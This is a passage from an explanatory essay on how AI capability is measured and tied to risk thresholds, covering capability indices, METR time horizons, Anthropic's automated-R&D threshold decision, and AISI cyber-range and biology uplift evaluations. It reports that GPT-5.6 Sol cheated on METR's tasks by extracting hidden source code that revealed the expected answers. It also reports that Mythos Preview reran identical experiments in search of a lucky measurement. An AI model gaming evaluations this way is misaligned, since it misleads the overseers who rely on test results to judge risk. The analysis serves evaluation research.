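Adding new models or benchmarks to the ECI can shift the values of old ones. Some researchers have tried to define ability in a way that does not depend on which other models are in the data. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts by rating test questions on 18 kinds of demand, the method discussed earlier as a check on what benchmarks measure. (It appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.) For each kind of demand, a written rubric describes levels from 0 to 5 and above, with three example questions per level. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions.

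A model's ability on one of these scales is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success when no other demand is higher. For knowledge of natural science, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 and an average accuracy of 62% on the relevant questions. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the hardest of those questions 500 times would lower the average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. Measuring ability this way therefore removes much of the distortion caused by a benchmark's mix of difficulties.

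The distances now depend on the rubric. Five people applied the levels fairly consistently, and GPT-4o agreed closely with their consensus, which is good evidence that level 4 demands more than level 3. But even perfect agreement would not show whether the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 4 to 5. One scale, Volume, has a more definite unit because its levels are proportional to the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to read and complete the task.

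In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) addresses a different weakness of fitted abilities: nobody has established what they measure. He argues that the main factor extracted from many benchmark scores often reflects little more than model size. In his own model, fitted to results from a public leaderboard, size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some measurement error. The model predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than an existing method based on scaling laws. This is evidence that it separates the capabilities better, which a regulator would want to know before relying on an index. But the result doesn't establish the spacing of the scale, because a monotone transformation of a capability, with the curves linking it to scores adjusted to match, would predict the same scores.

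### Hours of human work

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR timed skilled people on software tasks and had models attempt the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

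As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit a logistic curve to each model's results. If t is the time a task takes people, h is the model's horizon and β is a slope, then

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t)).

A model with a time horizon of h has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes people h, and its 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope of the curve at about 0.6. With logarithms to base 2, a model with a two-hour horizon would then complete 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes.

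This is the ECI's formula with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty, but METR measures difficulty with a clock, while Epoch infers it from the models' scores. Hours also have a true zero and equal units, and employers already buy work by the hour. A four-hour horizon is twice a two-hour horizon in human working time on these tasks at this success rate.

It is harder to say whether twice the horizon is also twice the capability. By Lewis's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719. If capability rose in proportion to the horizon, this one upgrade added more capability than all the work on AI up to and including Opus 4.5. On the 80% horizon, the upgrade is about 40% as large as everything before it, which is still hard to believe. Measured in doublings, the increase from 293 to 719 minutes is a more ordinary 1.3.

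### Why the horizon grows exponentially

Lewis also plotted each model's horizon against the plain percentage of METR's tasks it solved. The logarithm of the horizon is almost linear in this score, and the horizon doubles with each gain of about 6 percentage points. A steady rise in the score therefore appears as exponential growth in hours.

Suppose a test has ten groups of ten tasks. Tasks in the first group take people 1 minute, and the time doubles with each group, up to 512 minutes. If a model solves every task up to its time horizon, each additional group it solves adds 10 points to its score and doubles its horizon. If the designers had spread the tasks evenly from 1 minute to 512, doubling the horizon would double the score. METR's tasks are closer to the first arrangement, with lengths spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

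The forum post *How to game the METR plot* goes further, arguing that the straight line on METR's logarithmic chart follows almost automatically from the logistic fit. It supports this by deriving horizons from overall accuracy alone. The argument overstates the role of the curve. METR fits the curve to each model separately, and nothing in the fit requires the next model to solve more tasks or to find long tasks harder than short ones. Models do both fairly regularly, which is a finding about the models. But the post's derivation works well enough to show that a horizon adds less information to the raw score than its units suggest. When METR has only an overall score, it estimates the horizon in a similar way by assuming the average slope, and it warns of large errors when the horizon is far from the typical length of the benchmark's tasks.

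Lewis proposes that human time might exaggerate differences in capability because the time a person needs grows exponentially with how far a task's difficulty exceeds the person's ability. An adult recalls an answer from the times tables much faster than a child who hasn't memorised them can work it out, but the same adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer far sooner. Psychologists who study response times commonly model the logarithm of time for this reason, and find that differences in ability multiply the time taken. METR's staff were about ten times as fast as its outside testers on tasks from METR's own code, but few people would conclude that the staff were ten times as capable.

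If Lewis is right, the logarithm of the horizon is closer to an even scale of ability than the horizon itself, so a horizon that doubles at regular intervals reflects steady progress. A "two-hour task" also has no fixed length, because a different group of testers might have taken one hour or four. Lewis accepts that the same facts could instead mean that time is what matters, in which case a pupil who moves steadily up through a maths course really is improving exponentially.

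The two readings weight an hour very differently. If ability follows the logarithm of the horizon, an hour added to a one-hour horizon represents about seven times as much ability as an hour added to a ten-hour horizon. Someone who cannot choose between the readings has to allow for that sevenfold difference, which is too large for most comparisons of gaps.

How fast time horizons grow also depends on how one defines them. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data on people but defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

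### When the horizon stops being reliable

METR's test combines a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones. When Lewis changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at all the short tasks it had failed, its horizon fell by about a quarter. Better results on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A model can therefore receive a lower horizon even though it does better on some tasks and no worse on the rest. In such cases, the measure doesn't even rank models correctly.

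Lewis thinks the join may also help explain why horizons began to grow faster in 2024. Long tasks probably separate models more sharply than short ones, since they require many steps in a row to go right, and the leading models passed from the short set to the long one at about that time. The move to reasoning benchmarks may similarly explain the ECI's speed-up. Ho and colleagues found that the ECI predicts the logarithm of the horizon well, with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. But this agreement is weaker evidence for either measure than it appears, because a shared distortion would also make them agree.

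The leading models now solve so many of METR's tasks that small choices in the analysis have a larger effect on the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the fit lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, so the correction also changed the estimated growth rate.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how wide the uncertainty in time horizons has become. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon depends on how the evaluator treats these attempts.

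| Treatment of cheating attempts | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest value is more than 20 times the lowest, or over four doublings. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper limit of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement, so expressing a result in hours does not by itself make it precise. METR still judged, from other benchmark results and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks.

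### Elo ratings and money

Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same mathematics as the Rasch model. The chance that player A beats player B is

1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, whether the players are at 1,200 and 1,600 or at 2,400 and 2,800. Public leaderboards rate AI models in this way, with people voting for the better of two answers. As long as the formula predicts the results well, equal gaps in Elo multiply the odds of winning by equal amounts.

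The odds of winning are nearly all anyone wants to know about a chess player, but most work is not a contest. A model that beats another in 99.9% of programming competitions has odds of about a thousand to one. That doesn't make it a thousand times as good at programming, since it may make only slightly fewer mistakes each time. An attacker needs to get through a defended network more than to outscore another model.

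Money comes closer to what many decisions are about. If one model saves a company $2 million a year and its successor saves $3 million, we can interpret the extra million without a theory of capability. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress. But prices and savings also depend on competition, how quickly firms reorganise and whether anyone has built a useful product around the model, so revenue can jump long after the jump in capability that made it possible. Many harms also have no price that people would agree on.

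The scales differ most in what a step of equal size means.

| Measure | What equal steps mean | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Equal changes in the log-odds of success on any one benchmark, if all benchmarks share the logistic curve | Whether the gains in capability are equal |
| Rasch ability | Equal multiplication of the odds on every question | How the skill behind the answers grows |
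| Mokken scale | Nothing, since it gives only an order | The size of every gap |
| Zhou and colleagues' ability scales | Equal numbers of levels in a written rubric | Whether the levels are evenly spaced |
| Time horizon in hours | Equal amounts of human working time on METR's kind of task, at 50% success | Whether ability follows hours or their logarithm, and how much real work a model can take over |
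| Elo | Equal multiplication of the odds of beating an opponent | Performance at anything except the contest |
| Money | Equal sums paid or saved | The capability or harm behind them |

A rule about one of these quantities can use its unit directly. For example, Magic's threshold of a tenfold drop in the cost of finding new software flaws requires an estimate of cost but no scale of capability. A rule about danger still requires evidence of how danger changes with the ECI, hours or dollars, and converting a benchmark score into one of these units does not provide that evidence.

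## What happened when Anthropic used a capability trend to judge a threshold?

In April 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and development (R&D). Anthropic used a fitted index as part of the evidence and gives its full reasoning in the model's *System Card* (2026).

A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress by automating research, for example by compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic is worried about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and it wants the threshold to trigger early in that loop. Only a speed-up caused by AI counts, because extra staff or computing power could also raise the pace.

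Anthropic had tested earlier models on a set of automated research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not speed up research much. Mythos Preview did too well on the tasks for that argument to work. On a task to make a piece of code run faster, Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of human work, and the model reached almost 400-fold.

Anthropic therefore turned to the trend in general capability. The company argued that if progress had not accelerated at all, AI could not be accelerating it, and that if progress had accelerated, staff would have to find out why. The first inference can fail because growth in computing power could slow just as AI begins to speed up research, and the two effects could cancel and leave the trend straight.

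### Two lines and a ratio

Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, applies Epoch's formula to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch's public data, and most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own. Few models and benchmarks appear in both the public and internal data, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

Anthropic looked for an acceleration by plotting each Claude model's best AECI score against time, keeping only the models that had set a new record. It used each of the three record-setting models before Mythos Preview in turn as a breakpoint, fitted a line to the scores on each side, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint.

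The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the break is at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is at Opus 4.6. The early slope hardly changes, so almost all of the difference comes from the later line, which in the second case is based on only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced these two models 61 days apart, so delaying Mythos Preview by a month for extra safety checks would have cut the later slope by roughly a third, even though the model would have been the same.

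Anthropic checked the result by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and by removing whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the index using only the data available at each past release date, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. Anthropic describes the slope ratio as relatively stable under the removals, but acknowledges that the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data and the method. The evidence that the trend bent upward is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it bent. Anthropic was most uncertain about which benchmarks to include, and few benchmarks were hard enough to estimate Mythos Preview's score precisely. None of the checks it describes replaced the logistic curve with another shape.

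### The evidence that decided the case

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Most of the range for the slope ratio lay above 2, so the conclusion depended on what had caused the bend in the trend.

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they reported no significant help from the AI models of the time. The company considers this its most direct evidence, but it kept the details confidential, sharing more only with outside reviewers. It also noted that the slope up to Mythos Preview can reflect help only from older models, while the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview will do for its successors. In the first weeks, some staff claimed that the model had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but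 smaller than claimed or different in kind.

Anthropic's remaining argument against an AI-driven doubling was that progress speeds up by less than productivity does, because research also needs computing power to test ideas. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic put the effect on progress below twofold and estimated that a doubling would require roughly ten times as much uplift.

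Anthropic based the decision mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who applies its safety policy. After about six weeks of use inside the company, the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one example, it finished optimising some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code in search of a lucky measurement. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Outside testers found that it rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but judged its own ideas poorly.

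This kind of evidence is hard for outsiders to check. In May, a month after the decision, METR (2026) criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions in a similar staff survey from Anthropic's February risk report, which predated Mythos Preview. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

The productivity argument drew a detailed reply in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, starts by asking what "four times as productive" means. Suppose it means that AI helps as much as having all staff do everything L times as fast. Redwood estimates that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs, and that faster staff speed up only the first part. Its estimate of the overall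 pace, relative to the pace without AI, is

(2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3.

With L = 4, the pace rises about 1.75-fold. Doubling the pace requires an L of about 5.3, far below the 40 or so that Anthropic's estimate implies. Redwood is unsure of the exponent and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those values, L = 4 raises the pace about 1.3-fold or 2.1-fold, so the same survey answer could put Anthropic well below the threshold or just above it.

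Redwood's rough guess was that staff were working 1.55 times as fast, not four times. The formula converts 1.55 into a pace of about 1.2, so Redwood disputed Anthropic's arithmetic without claiming that the model had crossed the threshold. It also thought Anthropic had drawn the wrong conclusion from the fact that earlier models helped build Mythos Preview. If those weaker models had caused a large acceleration, we should expect Mythos Preview to cause a larger one.

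### The same trend on other scales

Anthropic and Redwood disagreed about what had caused the bend, but the size of the bend also depends on the scale. A slope ratio compares index points gained in one part of the scale with points gained in another. Suppose three models are released at equal intervals and score 140, 147 and 154, so progress on the index is steady. If capability doubles every 5 points, as the time horizon roughly did when Epoch launched its index, each 7-point step multiplies capability by 2^(7/5), or about 2.6. The second step therefore adds about 2.6 times as much capability as the first.

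If the scores are 140, 147 and 161, the slope ratio is 2, but the second step adds 9.6 times as much capability as the first. A scale that flattens towards the top has the opposite effect.

| How capability relates to the index | Second step ÷ first step: 140, 147, 154 | Second step ÷ first step: 140, 147, 161 |
|---|---|---|
| Each point is worth the same | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Capability doubles every 5 points | 2.6 | 9.6 |
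| A point's value halves every 10 points | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The doubling in speed disappears on the last scale. The bound on uneven scales derived earlier implies that Anthropic's lowest slope ratio guarantees a speed-up only if the most valuable index point in the range is worth less than 1.86 times the least valuable.

Anthropic's threshold could be assessed without an interval scale. If Anthropic would have taken twice as long to build Mythos Preview without help from AI, then AI doubled the pace of progress on any scale, because both times cover the same improvement. But nobody can observe how long it would have taken. Extending the old trend line gives an estimate, but it assumes that a point takes as long to gain at the top of the scale as it did lower down. Interviewing researchers avoids this assumption, although they may misjudge how much AI helped them.

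### What survives at a sharp bend

The slope ratio has a good mathematical defence. Let x(t) be the index score at time t and f a smooth increasing function that converts it into capability. By the chain rule, capability grows at the rate

f′(x) × dx/dt.

Suppose capability is a smooth function f of the index, and the index's slope changes sharply from v₁ to v₂ at a score of x₀. Capability grows at f′(x₀) × v₁ just before the bend and at f′(x₀) × v₂ just after it. As long as f′(x₀) is positive, the ratio of the second rate to the first is v₂/v₁, whatever the shape of f. A smooth change of scale therefore cannot create a sharp bend in a steady trend or remove an existing one.

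This does not contradict the 9.6-fold speed-up, because that figure compares whole steps, during which the value of a point changes a lot. Measuring only a short stretch on each side of the bend reduces the distortion.

| Points gained before and after the bend at 147 | Ratio if capability doubles every 5 points |
|---|---|
| 7 and 14 | 9.6 |
| 1.75 and 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 and 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.07 and 0.14 | 2.03 |

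Anthropic could not measure such short stretches. The trend up to Opus 4.6 contains eight models, and a line through them gives the average speed over the whole period. On another scale, that average may differ from the speed just before the bend. There are also too few models to tell whether the trend bent sharply. Three scores of 140, 147 and 161 fit a sharp bend at 147, but they also fit a smooth curve that a different scale could straighten.

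The defence also assumes that f is smooth, which may not hold when the set of benchmarks changes. If harder benchmarks start to determine the score at about the level where the trend bends, the scale itself may bend there. For example, if the same gain in capability added 1.5 times as many index points above that level as below it, a true speed-up of 1.24 would appear as 1.86. Lewis's concern that recent benchmarks may distort Epoch's index applies here too, and Anthropic had few benchmarks at Mythos Preview's level to check this against.

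Ho and colleagues tested how well an index of this kind can detect an acceleration. In simulations, they detected accelerations within two to three months, but with an average false-positive rate of 38%. At that rate, a detection multiplies the odds of a real acceleration by at most 2.6, which would raise a one-in-five chance to at most about two in five. Anthropic's refits at past release dates were a sensible response to this problem, but they had too few models to resolve it.

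Epoch also found that its public index began rising 1.95 times as fast in 2024, a ratio slightly above Anthropic's lowest figure for Mythos Preview. The arrival of reasoning models is a more obvious explanation for that change than AI automating research. A slope ratio near 2 is therefore weak evidence of a feedback loop unless other evidence suggests that AI caused the acceleration.

### Later models and METR's estimate

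Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. The line through the eight earlier models rises by 13.6 points a year. When Anthropic extended it, Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above, or about one month and five months of progress at the old pace. Opus 4.7 did not count toward the slope ratio because it scored below Mythos Preview and so did not set a record. Its score was compatible with a one-off jump at Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.7 came out too soon to show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research.

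Later estimates stayed near the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, included an updated threshold for automated R&D. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put AI's acceleration of research below a factor of 2. The private version called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2, and METR calculated from its figures that one indicator implied 1.97. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and that a card for a Haiku model estimated about 1.7.

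Anthropic also gave METR 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff, which led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The data included scores for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. With these scores included, the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The extra models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a one-off jump, though a slow period before late 2025 may have exaggerated the speed-up.

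METR's estimate also depended on the assumed scale. Brinsa reports that when METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The 95% interval covers only the error in each model's score, so it leaves out this uncertainty. The benchmark results are therefore compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling of speed.

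METR nevertheless judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It also based this judgement on interviews and on internal data that Anthropic withheld from the public version. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, which is consistent with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. By October 2026, it attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. If the pace had exactly doubled, this would mean that AI had raised it 1.8-fold. The estimates are too rough to distinguish 1.8 from 2, so they don't show whether Anthropic had reached the threshold.

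In informal polls that October, staff said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and the question may have differed from the one in April. Anthropic had estimated in April that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain of about 40-fold. But if AI had roughly doubled the pace while staff reported a 12-fold gain, that estimate was probably too high.

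Readers cannot check much of this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

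METR also re-examined the models Anthropic had in July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

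Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to tell investors about the threshold. In an amended prospectus, it warned that it might soon reach the threshold and admitted that it had not always recognised accelerations promptly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. On 10 November, it told investors that it had now met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's reason: "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that the two statements can both be true, because the system card covers a single model while the statement to investors concerns where the company expects its research to go.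 In April, Anthropic had written that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue. Its November judgement therefore relied on a forecast that the slope ratio for Mythos Preview could not have supported by itself.

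## How can a score cutoff be tied to real capability or harm?

Anthropic relied on a trend because Mythos Preview passed the tests that earlier models had failed, so those tests could no longer rule out danger. If a test had still worked, the company could have just checked whether the model scored above or below a cutoff, which doesn't require an interval scale. But using a cutoff requires evidence that models above it have the dangerous capability and models below it don't. Benchmark percentages don't provide that evidence, so it has to come from another source.

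### Judging the tasks one by one

Examiners face the same problem when they set a pass mark. A common solution is the Angoff method, which the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. Each expert on a panel imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates the probability that this candidate would get each question right. The sum of these probabilities is the number of correct answers the expert expects from that candidate. The average of these sums across the panel becomes the pass mark.

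Suppose three security experts do this for five hacking tasks. Their borderline candidate is a model that can barely take over a small company's network without human help.

| Task | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an exposed password | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Exploit a known software flaw | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Move from one machine to another | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
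| Gain administrator rights | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Find a new software flaw | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Expected number solved | 3.30 | 2.85 | 2.25 | 2.80 |

The cut score is 2.8 tasks out of 5, or 56%. The three experts' cut scores are 66%, 57% and 45%, so the average has a standard error of about 6 points. Another three experts could easily have arrived at 50% or 62%. If other experts disagree this much, reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 28 of them.

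No expert has to compare one score gap with another, so the method works on an ordinal scale. Averaging the experts' cut scores depends on the scale's spacing, but the panel could use the median, 57%, instead.

A larger panel doesn't remove an error that all its members share. In a laboratory trial reported by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of novices with only the internet would complete the main sequence of tasks, and 27% of those who also had AI models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. On one task, growing cells, the novices did much better than the researchers had expected. Angoff panels must make similar predictions about how often someone of a given ability will succeed.

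The method is also harder to apply to AI models than to pupils. Teachers have met many borderline pupils, but nobody knows what a model at the edge of a dangerous capability looks like. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. If a model reached 56% by solving the hard tasks and failing the easy ones, we would learn little about it from the panel's estimates.

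### Human baselines

Evaluators can also give the test to people whose abilities they already know. If professional penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their networks, average 60% and beginners average 20%, then a cutoff of 60% matches the average score of people who have the capability.

AISI grades its short hacking tasks this way. Of the 70 tasks it used to compare open and closed models, 18 need a technical background but little knowledge of security. Another 25 are at apprentice level (one to three years' experience), 19 at practitioner level (three to ten years), and 8 at expert level (more than ten years). AISI also estimates how long an expert would need for each task in its full collection. It timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them,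 so the baselines are weakest for the tasks that matter most in judging the strongest models.

Unlike a reference model, a human baseline doesn't rise with each new release. Jackson and colleagues warn that if companies compare new models only with earlier AI systems, they may come to treat growing potential for harm as normal progress.

Human performance is a weak basis for inferring what a model with the same score can do. A person who can solve expert-level hacking puzzles has usually learned other skills, such as how to plan a long operation, that the model may lack. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks but fell behind it on a long simulated attack, so even two models with similar puzzle scores can differ in what they can carry out.

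### Simulating the attack

That long attack, which AISI calls "The Last Ones", more closely resembles the attack people fear. A model starts with access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to take it over. No panel has to set the cut score, because the model either takes over the network or doesn't.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks in April 2026. Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI first reported 2 complete attacks in 10 attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and later reported 3.

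| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2, later reported as 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 |

One complete attack is enough to show that a model can carry out the attack under the test's conditions, but how often it can do so is much less certain. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%, so these attempts alone don't prove that the newer version of Mythos Preview is better. But the newer version also completed AISI's second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

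The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168 per successful run.

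Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that made this attack easier than a real one: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody responded to the intrusion, one of Windows' own protections was off, and a mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems sooner than intended. But AISI thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results, which it calls a floor for what the models can do.

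The result applies almost directly to a company with a network like Zero Energy and nobody watching it. For a company with a capable security team, the result is a reason to worry but doesn't measure how vulnerable the company is. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that it doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

### Trials of what people can do with a model

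Many biological threats depend on what people can do with a model's help, which a simulation of the model working alone doesn't measure. An uplift trial measures it by giving some people access to a model and comparing them with others who have none.

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public laboratory trial of this kind between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

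The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have had no effect on the novices' chances, or even lowered them, but it probably didn't triple them.

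Novices who used the models in the trial did little better than those who didn't, even though the researchers had chosen the models for their benchmark results and leading models were already outperforming experts on several biology benchmarks. These models would have exceeded a cutoff set at expert level, but a regulator who took that to mean they would enable novices to do this work would have overestimated how much they helped. On this evidence, a high biology score doesn't show that novices using a model pose a large danger.

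One possible reason is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. In the molecular cloning task, the models often gave novices incorrect sequences and materials. Much of the work is also manual, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Lack of effort is a less convincing explanation, because participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

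The trial does not show that high scores are harmless. With so few completions, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the main outcome. It also tested mid-2025 models with novices, and trained biologists may know how to get more out of them. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

A threshold stated as uplift would make the trial's result easier to use, because nobody would have to convert benchmark points into danger. If a policy required new safeguards once AI tripled novices' chances of success on a typical task, the trial would be fairly good evidence that these models were below that threshold. If the threshold were a 1.5-fold increase, the trial couldn't show whether the models had reached it, because 1.5 is well inside the interval.

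### Turning scores into probabilities

Trials like this are too slow and expensive to run for every model, so evaluators need a way to combine occasional strong evidence with routine test scores. Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to do this for cyber threats. In these diagrams, each node is an uncertain quantity, such as a model's skill or the strength of a defence, and arrows show which quantities affect others. Each node has a table of probabilities, and the network recalculates all of them when new evidence arrives.

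They object to thresholds that treat every model above the line as dangerous and every model below it as safe. A small invented network shows the alternative. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a new model can take over a defended network. A model with this capability would get a high score on a certain hacking benchmark 90% of the time, and a model without it 30% of the time. If the score is high, the probability that the model has the capability is

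(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43.

If the score is low, the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.03 that the model has the capability. Suppose that an attack with the model's help succeeds half the time if the model has the capability and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The chance that the attack succeeds is then 27% after a high score and 11% after a low one. A regulator who tolerates at most a 20% chance would restrict the model only after a high score.

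The network uses only whether a score is high or low, so an ordinal scale is enough. But the answer depends on the probabilities. An evaluator who started from a probability of one in twenty instead of one in five would get a 15% chance of a successful attack after a high score, and would approve the model.

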